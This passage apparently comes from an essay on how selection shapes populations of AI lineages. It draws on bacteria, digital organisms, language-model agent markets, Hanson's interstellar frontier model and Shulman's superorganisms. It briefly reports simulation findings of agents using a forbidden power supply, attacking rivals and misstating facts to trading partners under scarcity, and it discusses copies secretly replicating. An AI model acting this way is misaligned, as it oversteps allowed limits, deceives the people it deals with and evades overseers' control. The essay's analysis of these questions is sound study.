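| *P. fluorescens*, shaken | 10 days | Nothing | 1 |
| Three *E. coli* strains, undisturbed plates | 7 days | Patches in which a strain's enemies are scarce | 3 |
| Three *E. coli* strains, flasks or scrambled plates | 7 days | Nothing | 1 |

Mixing made a single winner more likely but didn't guarantee one, since more than one type could persist in Lenski's well-mixed flasks. Supplying a single nominal resource didn't guarantee one either. Several types lasted where being rare brought some advantage, and otherwise one took over. The number of types may also have depended on how long the experiment ran, because a new niche that depends on a rare mutation takes time to appear. The shaken *P. fluorescens* populations had days or weeks to diversify, whereas Lenski's had decades.

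For AI, what happens to a model after it has lost most of its users is therefore more informative than the number of models on sale. The model may persist, like S in a flask full of acetate, if customers then have a new reason to choose it, such as insurance against the leading model's failures. Without such a reason, it may be displaced, as the longer RNA was in Spiegelman's tubes.

### Where AI agents differ from microbes

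These populations depended on copying errors for new types. In an earlier run with the droplet system, random mutations left about 60% of the host RNAs unable to make a working enzyme. A million exact copies of one model won't turn into parasites and specialists by accident. Retraining can produce new types, but it is slow compared with bacterial reproduction. If one cycle of training and deployment takes three months, matching the plate experiment's 66 generations would take more than 16 years. An extinct model can also be restored as long as somebody keeps the file, much as Lenski can restart a population from the freezer.

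Foresight could lead a company to spare a rival or to eliminate it. The toxin-making strain killed the only competitor that was holding the resistant strain back, and then died out itself. A company that foresaw such an outcome might leave a weak rival in business. But a company that noticed a rival living on its by-products, as S lives on L's acetate, could start using them itself.

Host B got nothing in return for copying the other RNAs. A company in its position could charge for access or cut off the free riders. This might leave fewer lineages, since in the simulation host B drove out host A once the specialist parasite was gone. If the law allows it, two owners can also agree by contract to serve different customers, which can keep competitors apart as effectively as an unshaken vial.

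The ability to redesign an agent may matter most. *E. coli* can't combine L's fast growth with S's quick switch to acetate, because the cell's chemistry forces a trade-off between them and mutation works within that limit. An AI developer can get around such a limit by training both types and sending each task to whichever suits it, in which case the market would still contain two types but one developer would own both.

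## Experiments with digital organisms and language-model agents

Researchers have also run evolution experiments on software. A computer can record each program's full ancestry, and the programs need processor time and memory to run, the same resources AI copies have to pay for. The older experiments used short programs that copied themselves. In the newest ones, a simulated market determines which language-model agents are copied and which are removed.

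### Tierra: competing for processor time and memory

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which processor time serves as energy and memory as space. Ray, an ecologist, wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. After about 400,000 steps, the program and its descendants had filled 80% of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to the memory and copying mistakes produced new types of program. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs that evolved on real machines might be difficult to eradicate.

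When every program received the same amount of time per turn, shorter ones finished copying sooner, and genomes shrank. The smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Like the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes, these programs lost the parts they did not need for copying.

Some programs even lost the copying routine. Changing a single bit could make a program incorrectly measure its own length as 45 instructions, so it left the routine out of its offspring. The offspring still multiplied by running a neighbour's routine, much as the RNA parasites relied on their hosts' enzyme. Some hosts then evolved immunity. Others became "hyper-parasites", which took processor time from any parasite that ran their code and used that time to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction and filled the memory with close relatives.

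Ray also switched mutation off and let types of different lengths compete. Types with 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle, but a type with 93 died out after competing with the 79-instruction type for about six million steps. In a larger contest between 20 host types, only the eight smallest remained after 30 million steps. When Ray repeated the contest with one type of parasite added, 15 host types and the parasite survived. Ray describes only one run of each, so chance may have affected the exact numbers, but the difference is large. Competition favoring types that needed less computation to copy eliminated most of the host types in the first contest, and adding the parasite prevented about half of these extinctions.

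### Avida: how the supply of resources affects the number of types

Programs in Avida, a later system, can get extra processor time by performing simple logical calculations. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used Avida to study how the abundance of resources affects the number of types that evolve.

Each of nine calculations drew on its own resource, and the more programs performed a calculation, the less each of them earned from it. The population stayed at 3,000 programs. Newborn programs replaced others at random, so there were no separate regions. Every run began with a single type that could do none of the calculations. The team varied the inflow of all nine resources together, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step. They counted distinct types using the programs' family tree.

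The number of types was highest at intermediate inflow, reaching six in one run. In that run, each type was the heaviest user of at least one resource. A type that became rare could recover because its rivals left much of that resource unused. At the lowest inflow, the calculations used more energy than they brought in, and one type lived on the basic energy that every program received. At the highest inflow, the simplest calculations alone could support the whole population, so using a neglected resource brought no advantage and the fastest-copying type took over.

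This fits competitive exclusion. At the highest inflow, only space in the population of 3,000 was still scarce, and all types needed it equally. An AI economy in Malthusian equilibrium may be closer to the intermediate case if it contains many kinds of work, because copying lowers the pay for each kind separately. But in Avida, nine resources never supported more than six types. One type in the six-type run used five of the resources, and occasionally a new type drove out two existing ones at once. A general-purpose AI model could likewise drive out several specialists at once.

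### Replicators that nobody wrote

Both Ray and Chow's team started with a working replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. In each round, their software joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

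Some of the same researchers later studied how replicators appear separately from how they spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested about five million interacting programs before finding the first replicator. When they instead drew strings at random from a well-chosen mix of characters, they needed only about 94,000 strings. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but a replicator could not take over without it.

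Another program could also overwrite a lone replicator before it multiplied. When Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues added one hand-written replicator to a random population, replicators took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. A new AI lineage with few copies could likewise disappear through bad luck, although an owner who keeps the file can try again.

How fast replicators spread depended on which programs could meet. If any program can meet any other and replicators double every round, one copy takes 16 rounds to fill half of a population of 131,072. On a grid where programs reach at most two cells away, it takes at least 64 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a grid also let variants coexist and compete, as the undisturbed plates did for bacteria. However, these programs didn't have to earn the computing resources they ran on, so the experiments can't show what happens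 when copies have to.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested this with language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. The founders' prompts were 20 variations on one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

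Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, there was no fine, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. Any agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. To create the new agent, the software chose one of the five surviving agents with the highest average profit and had the model rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the payment rules, so no agent could plan around them.

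The team ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no money and with agents removed at random. The table gives averages.

| | Wrong answers cost money | Tokens cost money | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
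| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Leading lineage's share | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market where tokens cost money, although the rules did not penalise accuracy. The model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, but the surviving prompts instructed it not to. One began "You are a silent calculator". In the other market, surviving prompts instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations.

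### Separating selection from chance

Some founding lineages would have disappeared even if all the prompts had been equally good, because a lineage ends when its last agent is removed. The neutral condition measures this effect. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also picked at random. Variation and inheritance continued, but no prompt had an advantage.

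Turnover was almost the same in the neutral condition and the token market, so the two are directly comparable. The leading lineage ended with an average of 93% of the agents in the token market, which selected on cost, compared with 32% in the neutral condition, where only chance operated. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, so the leader must have averaged about 65% in the other two.

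The comparison is less direct for the accuracy market, where fewer agents went bankrupt. A standard model of random replacement suggests that chance alone would have left about ten founding lineages at that slower turnover. Selection probably eliminated about half of those.

In the neutral runs, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without selection, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Rewriting may therefore account for part of the improvement in the accuracy market. It can't explain the collapse in the token market, because any bias it introduced was in the opposite direction.

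### Why charging for tokens left fewer lineages

At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets, 209 units a round in the token market, where tokens cost money, and 215 in the accuracy market, where wrong answers did. By the last round, the average agent made a profit of 70 in the accuracy market but still lost 60 in the token market. Bankruptcies therefore continued in the token market but became less of a threat in the accuracy market.

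The markets also differed in whether agents could tie. In the accuracy market, no agent could do better than answer every question correctly, so several lineages could share the top places. In the token market, an agent could almost always earn more by writing less. This may be why one lineage so often pulled ahead, though the experiment did not test this.

The strong concentration also depended on the replacement rule. A surviving agent that ranked sixth left no descendants, however close it came to fifth place. In a real market, a slightly less profitable agent would usually get some new customers. Each agent also made up 5% of the population, so every small lineage was close to extinction.

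There was only one task, so a weaker lineage had no other work to turn to. The buyer in the token market paid even for wrong answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues note that poor agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work. As a next step, they suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens.

The experiment tested which agents survive when most can't cover their running costs. It did not test whether copying leads to that situation, because the population was fixed at 20 and every answer earned 100, so extra copies could not push pay down. All the agents used the same weights, so they formed a single lineage in every condition when grouped by model, and the 93% is the share of one branch of that lineage. The researchers' software did all the copying, which makes this a breeder scenario rather than an ecosystem one.

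### What cost competition does to the number of lineages

Ray's contest and the token market each began with 20 types that made their living in the same way. Competition over cost left eight types in Ray's contest and usually one in the token market. Diversity lasted better when something specifically held back the common types, such as a parasite in Tierra or crowding on a resource in Avida. Low income alone doesn't determine how many lineages survive. A market that pays every agent only its running cost can still support several lineages if they do different work.

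Agents in the token market faced high token costs and had only one kind of work, so either could have caused the concentration. A better test would keep the charge for tokens but offer several kinds of question, each paying less as more agents answered it. If several lineages then survived, the shared task would be the more likely cause.

Running costs also affect which models survive. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents built on larger and smaller models spend energy to act and earn it by completing jobs. When the researchers halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, while the three small models lasted throughout. The break-even rule predicts this, since a copy that costs less to run can survive on less work. Two agents became more efficient with fewer jobs when they could cooperate, possibly because a shorter list was easier to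 choose from.

### Whether scarcity makes agents cooperate

Agents near subsistence might help one another survive, or they might fight over what is left. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 language-model agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack or move, and varied how much food each needed per turn. The agents traded most at a medium level of need, which Pasichnyk interprets as a sign that moderate pressure encourages cooperation.

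| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns before the game ended | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

The evidence for a decline under high pressure is weak. At the highest pressure in the table, the game ended after 20 turns because nearly all the agents had died, but until then they traded about twice as often per turn as agents under the least pressure. The peak also comes from a single run. In an earlier, less controlled series with even higher pressure, agents did little except move around looking for food before they died.

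*TerraLingua* (2026) gives some support to the idea that moderate scarcity helps. Its agents coordinated more when food was moderately scarce, and were more aggressive and territorial when it was abundant. Other simulations provide evidence against this idea. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents with plentiful resources reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. When resources were scarce, according to Pasichnyk's summary, agents using GPT-4o and Gemini attacked others at rates above 80%. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents shared a battery fairly until it was empty, then all turned to a forbidden power supply. They did so sooner when the battery was small.

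Scarcity may also make agents less honest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that the odds of a misaligned message, such as a misstatement to a trading partner, were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. The link was weaker and no longer statistically clear when different language models judged the messages, so the evidence is tentative.

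The clearest result comes from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), in which agents had their own task and a limited number of turns, and doing favours for others used up those turns. They did favours in 86% of cases with 15 turns, 43% with eight and none with four. When the researchers told them to help where possible, the rate with four turns rose from zero to 87%. The agents had therefore been able to help even with four turns, and the instruction mattered more than the shortage.

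Selection could change this, because a market may remove the agents that help. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated donation game over ten generations, with the better-performing half surviving each time. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation grew among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those using GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so biased copying of strategies might explain either trend.

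*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined a game in which group members contribute to avoid a shared loss. Every model contributed something even when scripted partners made every contribution a waste, which suggests that the models' generosity was partly habit. The study then let strategies spread according to their payoffs. When the whole population was one group, the smallest contributor did best and the group avoided the loss less often. In a larger population that mixed at random between groups, agents that contributed exactly their fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. A free rider always ends up with more than its partners in the same group, but it can do worse than fair contributors in other groups because its own group is more likely to suffer the loss.

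## The race for unclaimed resources in space

The agents in these simulations competed for a fixed supply of jobs, food or processor time. AI lineages that could build their own machines might escape such limits, because other star systems have matter and energy that nobody owns. Who ends up with those resources would depend on who reaches them first and whether anyone can take them later.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

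In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson pictures space as a near-empty desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later and less technical account, suggests that a seed could range in size from a grain of pollen to a battleship, and might carry the information to build trillions of minds.

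Hanson assumes that whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it, because claims would be very hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. In his model, colonists choose how long to build before launching, how fast and how far their seeds fly, and how well to protect them against dust and breakdowns. Their descendants tend to make the same choices. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone.

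Most seeds fail on the way. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip, the colony has on average

G = N / A

surviving successors. N rises with the time spent building, and A rises with the distance flown. If a seed flies a distance x, and the time from one landing to the next is T, the lineage advances at an average speed of x / T. The colonists at the leading edge are those whose choices

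maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

A lineage dies out if G, the average number of new colonies founded by seeds from each oasis, stays below 1. If G is above 1, members of the lineage can sacrifice some seeds to spread faster, by launching earlier or flying farther before they stop. Those that do so reach the empty oases first. This continues until G falls to exactly 1, when deaths in flight cancel the growth of colonies at the oases, however fast that growth is.

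Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of them fail every 10 light-years, and that a colony's growth slows sharply after 200 years. The table compares three strategies, each of which leaves one survivor on average.

| Years spent building | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
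| 100 | 8 | 30 | 160 | 19 |
| 200 | 1,024 | 100 | 400 | 25 |
| 400 | 4,096 | 120 | 640 | 19 |

Colonists who build for 200 years and then send seeds 100 light-years win this race. If some of them send seeds only 50 light-years at a time, 32 seeds from each colony survive, but they advance at only 17% of the speed of light. After 1,200 years, they could have a million colonies for each one they started with, at a distance of 200 light-years. Those who travel 100 light-years at a time have no more colonies than at the start, but they are 300 light-years out and can choose among the empty oases there.

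Racers will also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If better shielding halved the rate of failure, 32 seeds could replace 1,024 over the same 100 light-years, so racers could put up to 32 times as many resources into each seed.

Selection at the frontier thus favours speed over everything else. Colonies spend little on comforts and disregard what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind find fewer and poorer oases, and try risky strategies that are unlikely to work but might let them catch up.

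The model is hard to test because a region that such a wave had crossed might look much like an unvisited one. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the model's assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

Hanson also acknowledged that the 1998 model leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave had left. A second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would have reached about half as much space at any given time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Within that space, the two waves could coexist by using different resources, like the bacteria, some of which lived on glucose and others on its waste.

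### Whether patient settlers can keep up

A group with aims other than speed, such as creating many happy lives, can keep its place at the front by postponing those aims. Its seeds fly as fast as anyone's, and its colonies spend resources on other aims only once no empty oases remain within reach. This matters because most of what people care about would disappear from the front if only lineages that valued nothing but speed could stay there.

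This plan barely slows a seed. A seed already has to carry an AI, star maps and a library of engineering, so the instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to its data, and most of its mass is fuel and machinery. If the instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would affect its progress far more.

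In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so settlers can only ever get to those within some billions of light-years, and selection can act only over that distance. The patient group also has no reason to burn the last oases, since there is nowhere left to race to.

Selection also needs variation, and a seed can prevent accidental changes by carrying several copies of its instructions, comparing them and correcting any differences.

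One objection is that an AI that redesigns itself to suit each new oasis might alter its goals even if it copied every file perfectly. If this produced a faster variant, the frontier would help it survive. Lavrentovich and Nelson (2014), in *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers*, modelled tumours as spheres of cells and found that a mutant with a small advantage can be at least 100 times as likely to survive on a steadily growing surface as on one that renews its cells without growing.

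Patience might also have other drawbacks, since somebody has to supply the resources for seeds whose benefits come billions of years later. And if occupied oases are hard to defend, patient settlers might have to use most of the resources they had saved to build weapons.

Hanson has conceded that patient settlers could secure a large part of the unburned resources if they controlled a large part of the early frontier. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this required a lot of foresight and self-control. That is a serious obstacle for people but less of one for software, whose designers can build in patience.

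### Who holds the oases behind the front

Racing colonists sometimes leave a few settlers behind. Hanson argues that these settlers could defend their oasis against late arrivals and then send seeds to nearby deserted oases. Long after the front had passed, a lineage's control of a region would depend on its share of the front multiplied by the fraction of oases where it left settlers.

Suppose lineage A makes up 90% of the front and leaves settlers at one oasis in 1,000, while lineage B makes up 10% and leaves them at one in 20. A then starts with 0.09% of the region's oases and B with 0.5%. If both spread equally fast into the empty oases, B ends up with about 85% of the region. Leaving settlers behind slows a lineage only slightly, so selection at the front acts only weakly against it. The lineage that dominates the front may therefore end up with little of the territory it crossed.

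### One way of life under many rulers

Colonists at the leading edge would all behave in nearly the same way, because those with slower strategies would have fallen behind. Yet no government could rule them all, since its orders and ships can't travel faster than light. If a frontier had 10,000 self-governing colonies descended from one seed, the effective number of lineages would be 1, while the effective number of independent powers could be as high as 10,000.

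The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, notes that messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. Messages take thousands of years to cross the galaxy and can take millions to travel between galaxies. Because of these delays, a singleton might govern the solar system and nearby stars but lose control of anything much larger.

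A central government that wanted to shape the frontier would also have to act early. Hanson argues that while the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who left against its wishes. Once its growth slows, fast-moving colonists soon get beyond its reach. The government could still shape the frontier if every colonist it sent worked to stop neighbours and descendants from changing, but it would have to arrange this before they left.

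Some cooperation could survive at the front. Hanson suggests that intense competition might favour "threads" of colonists who exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. The better threads would slowly take over more of the front, so the independent powers might be alliances of many oases rather than single oases.

### How bacterial colonies split into sectors

Bacteria spreading over a plate show how a moving front can divide into separate territories. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They put a drop of about a million cells on a plate and watched the colony spread for four days. The centre stayed speckled, but farther out the colours separated into wedge-shaped sectors, a few of which reached the edge.

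Neither strain had an advantage. Only cells within about 0.07 millimetres of the edge could pass on their genes to the next layer, so only a few cells founded each new stretch of territory, and one colour took it over by chance. In another colony, where one colour started at 5%, only two patches of that colour grew into sectors that reached the edge. The boundaries between sectors also wandered at random, and when two met, they permanently cut off the sector between them from the edge.

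The shape of an expanding population's front affects how many single-lineage sectors last. Hallatschek and Nelson (2008), in *Life at the front of an expanding population*, showed that sector boundaries on a straight front keep meeting until one sector is left. The edge of a round colony lengthens as it grows, which pulls the boundaries apart, so several sectors can last. The number of surviving sectors rises with the square root of the colony's starting radius. *A Quantitative Test of Population Genetics Using Spatio-Genetic Patterns in Bacterial Colonies* (2011) confirmed this prediction in two species. Settlers spreading in all directions from one star would also have a growing front, which would help several lineages stay on it.

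A faster strain can still surround a slower one. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, studied this with yeast. The faster strain's sector widens along two spirals, which eventually meet on the far side of the colony. If it spreads faster by a fraction s, they meet when the radius is

R = R₀ × e^(π / √(s × (2 + s)))

where R₀ is the starting radius. With a 10% advantage, the colony's radius has to grow about 950-fold before this happens. With a 1% advantage, it has to grow about 4.2-billion-fold.

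Similar geometry gives a rough estimate for space. Suppose two lineages each hold half of a spherical frontier and race outward at constant speeds, from a radius of R₀ = 10 light-years to R = 10 billion light-years. If the faster lineage has a fractional speed advantage of s, the boundary between them shifts towards the slower one by √(s × (2 + s)) × ln(R / R₀) radians. An advantage of about 0.3% is enough to push the slower lineage off the frontier. At 0.1%, the slower lineage still holds about a tenth of it. At one part in a trillion, which is how much the patient settlers' instructions slow them down, it keeps almost exactly half.

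These figures may overstate how safe slower lineages would be. A yeast cell can't pass through a rival's sector, but a seed might fly past a rival's oases, because the space between them is almost empty.

### Head starts

If seeds can pass through each other's territory, what protects a slower lineage is leaving first. Suppose it leaves h years before a rival that flies at speed v and is faster by a fraction s. The rival catches up after

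distance ≈ v × h / s

At close to the speed of light, a rival that is 0.1% faster makes up a ten-year head start within about 10,000 light-years, less than the width of the Milky Way. A rival that is faster by one part in a trillion would need ten trillion light-years, a distance far beyond the reachable universe. A short head start is therefore more than enough to protect patient settlers whose ships are as good as their rivals', but not those whose ships are noticeably worse.

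Colonists sometimes do better by delaying departure. In Hanson's model, if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, leading-edge colonists wait until growth at their oasis begins to slow. By the same reasoning, the first settlers should not leave the solar system in earnest while its economy is still speeding up. A crew that left sooner could find its destination occupied by people who left later in better ships.

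A political head start on Earth could also turn into a lasting claim to resources in space. Stone, who has written about the dangers of interstellar travel, imagines one superpower that can expand to other stars and another that can't. The second might threaten mutual destruction unless it gets half the galaxy. Stone doubts that anyone would believe the threat, because its leaders would be risking their own destruction for distant stars. The first superpower could then take everything without fighting.

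### Attack and defence between stars

A head start is worth much less if latecomers can conquer what the first settlers have built. One reason to expect defenders to have the advantage is that invaders need so much fuel to stop. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invaders can't count on anything at their destination to slow them down, so their ships must carry fuel for braking and accelerate that fuel too. If the exhaust leaves a ship at a fifth of its cruising speed, stopping one kilogram of ship takes about 147 kilograms of fuel. Settlers who land at an empty oasis also have to brake, but they don't have to bring enough force to defeat an established economy.

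Weapons that don't have to stop are more dangerous. A laser beam arrives without warning because no signal can travel faster. But 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global problems, notes that a beam can't change course. Someone firing at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat drifted from its expected path by one metre per second, it would be off course by about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun when the beam arrived.

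Stars and planets follow predictable paths and can't dodge long-range weapons. The largest and most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy may not be able to dodge them either, so settlers might have to choose between safety and wealth. Even so, Hanson argues that these weapons would mostly let an attacker destroy an oasis rather than take its resources. They would be useful for deterrence or revenge, or to a lineage that only wanted to eliminate its rivals.

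The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that such conflicts would be common. In Ćirković's summary of the argument, settlers in different places would evolve into different species with different cultures and religions. They would live in constant fear of one another, much as Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government.

Ćirković replies that plunder between stars would hardly ever be worth the effort. Defenders would know their own system better, could concentrate their forces and, if they were losing, could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. Zealots would need fewer resources to spread their beliefs by radio than by conquest.

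Ćirković also dismisses Torres's suggestion that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, which is what converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release.

These arguments against wars of conquest are strong while there is plenty of empty space, but weaker once settlers have claimed everything within reach. Ćirković's further claim, that minds no longer shaped by biology would lose their aggression, is less convincing, because in Hanson's model a race for empty oases could select for ruthless behaviour again, whatever the first settlers were like.

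A more basic disagreement is about diversity. Torres treats the growing differences between settlers as a source of war. Ćirković answers that the worst violence in history came from attempts to force people to be alike, and that Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing differences on Earth too. Both could be right about different dangers, since a government strong enough to prevent wars between settlers could also oppress them.

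Interstellar war might also destroy many powers without leaving one in charge. *Space settlement and the time of perils* discusses warnings by Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney. It accepts that many settlements would be vulnerable but questions whether all would be. If defence is much easier than attack, whoever settles each region first could keep it indefinitely, and an early division among many powers would last. If attack is easier, an early lead could grow into domination, and the lineages most likely to survive would be those that hid or kept moving.

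### Claims agreed before departure

Racing is wasteful even if nobody fights. Suppose two powers each own half of one galaxy and race for a second, and each one's share of the second galaxy equals its share of their combined spending on the race. If the first power spends a and the other spends b, measured in galaxies, the first ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

Given what the other spends, each power does best by spending 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed beforehand to split it equally, each would have had a whole galaxy. The waste grows with the number of competitors. Ten powers that each owned a tenth of the first galaxy would together spend 90% of it competing for the second.

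This formula may exaggerate the waste, because extra energy adds very little speed close to the speed of light. Accelerating a ship from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and makes it less than 1% faster. If a small fraction of a galaxy's energy is enough to launch plenty of seeds at nearly the highest useful speed, most of that energy will be left after the race. But an oasis goes to whoever arrives first, however narrowly, and racers can also use energy to launch more seeds or armed escorts. How much of their resources they would burn is an open question.

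The answer affects the strategy-stealing argument that a group with good aims can keep its share of the future by copying whatever its rivals do. Copying works well for racing, as the patient settlers show, but less well for threats, and the race may still leave everyone poorer.

Suppose an all-out attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both sides, while without an attack each side has an even chance of winning. A ruthless power values its own victory at 10 and everything else at 0. Attacking is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth 5, so others will believe its threats. A cautious power values its own victory at 10, its rival's at 6 and the ruin of both at 0. Attacking is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth 8, so nobody will believe the same threat. If the ruthless power threatens the cautious one, surrendering is worth 6 to the cautious power and suffering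 the attack only 3.6, so it gives in even though the two are equally strong.

An agreement on borders could prevent both the waste and the threats if the parties could enforce it. Enforcement is easiest before departure, while they can still inspect each other's seeds and punish cheating. Afterwards, it would require either an authority with forces near every border or neighbours willing to act together. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, an essay about dangers that could destroy a whole galaxy, argues that shared norms would probably not hold among billions of civilisations with different goals, since a few violators could undermine them for everyone.

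The essay also discusses sending the same AI to every star, so that each colony uses its resources in much the same way. If the designers built the agreed borders into that AI, the colonies might keep to them without further policing. The essay suggests that a central location could send out updates as knowledge improved, but that this location would be a single point of failure. Without updates, a mistake in the original AI would be copied to every star.

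## Whether copies of one model act as a bloc

Sending the same AI to every star would unite the colonies only if its copies kept acting together. For the same reason, a count of lineages on Earth may not show how many blocs there are. If one lineage makes up 90% of all running copies, those copies might pursue a common plan, compete with one another for customers or do what their various owners ask.

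### Shulman's case for superorganisms

People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, bored and distracted, and Shulman reasoned that brain emulations would too. Somebody could save an emulation's state when it was working at its best, load a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but emulations that cared more about their lineage's aims would accept deletion, so their lineage could get more work out of each machine.

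Deletion also makes experiments easier. A lineage could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies of one mind, keep those that learned best and start the next round from them. If the best methods differ from mind to mind, rivals can't simply adopt them, and the lineage's lead grows with every round.

Copies start with the motives of the saved original, so the lineage can learn about all of them by testing a few in staged situations and inspecting their software. Experience might later change a copy's values, so the lineage could replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the tested state.

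Shulman expected some people to agree to such a life. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with a narrower idea of survival might still accept deletion for a cause, just as some soldiers are willing to die for their country.

Copies with a common aim can also limit their own numbers without a law requiring it. In the earlier worked example, a lineage earns the most if it stops at 25,000 copies, each selling its work for $2 an hour. A selfish copy could gain about $1 an hour by secretly making another copy and keeping the profit. The extra copy lowers everyone's pay by only 0.004 cents an hour, but this adds up to about $1 across the lineage, and nearly all of the loss falls on the others. If every copy cheats once, there are 50,000 copies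 earning $1.41 each, and the lineage's hourly profit falls from $25,000 to about $20,700. If they keep cheating, it falls to zero. Members of a superorganism would have no reason to cheat, because the extra copies would not raise the lineage's total profit.

Shulman also saw a military advantage. If two powers could each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants, people who value their own lives would be deterred. A superorganism might instead treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members on captured hardware. It could also staff an entire army, civil service and police force with copies of one tested state, including as many as one police copy for every other resident. Shulman noted that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

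Today's AI models already work partly as Shulman described, in that each new job usually starts from the same saved weights. Every developer can run its models this way, so the practice gives no lineage an advantage, though differences in loyalty and restraint still could.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson granted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but doubted that they gain much and thought that keeping values the same could take a lot of resources. Agents that agree completely about their aims can still coordinate poorly. Two lifeguards who both want to save a swimmer may each leave it to the other. Exact copies may be especially prone to this, because they tend to make the same guess about who should act.

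Hanson also pointed out that species and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in large ones, such as nations. This is weaker evidence about copies, since no nation has had a million citizens with the same mind. But copies would have to adapt to different jobs, and their values might drift apart as a result. Hanson doubted that a mind's values are separate enough from the rest of it to stay the same while everything else changes.

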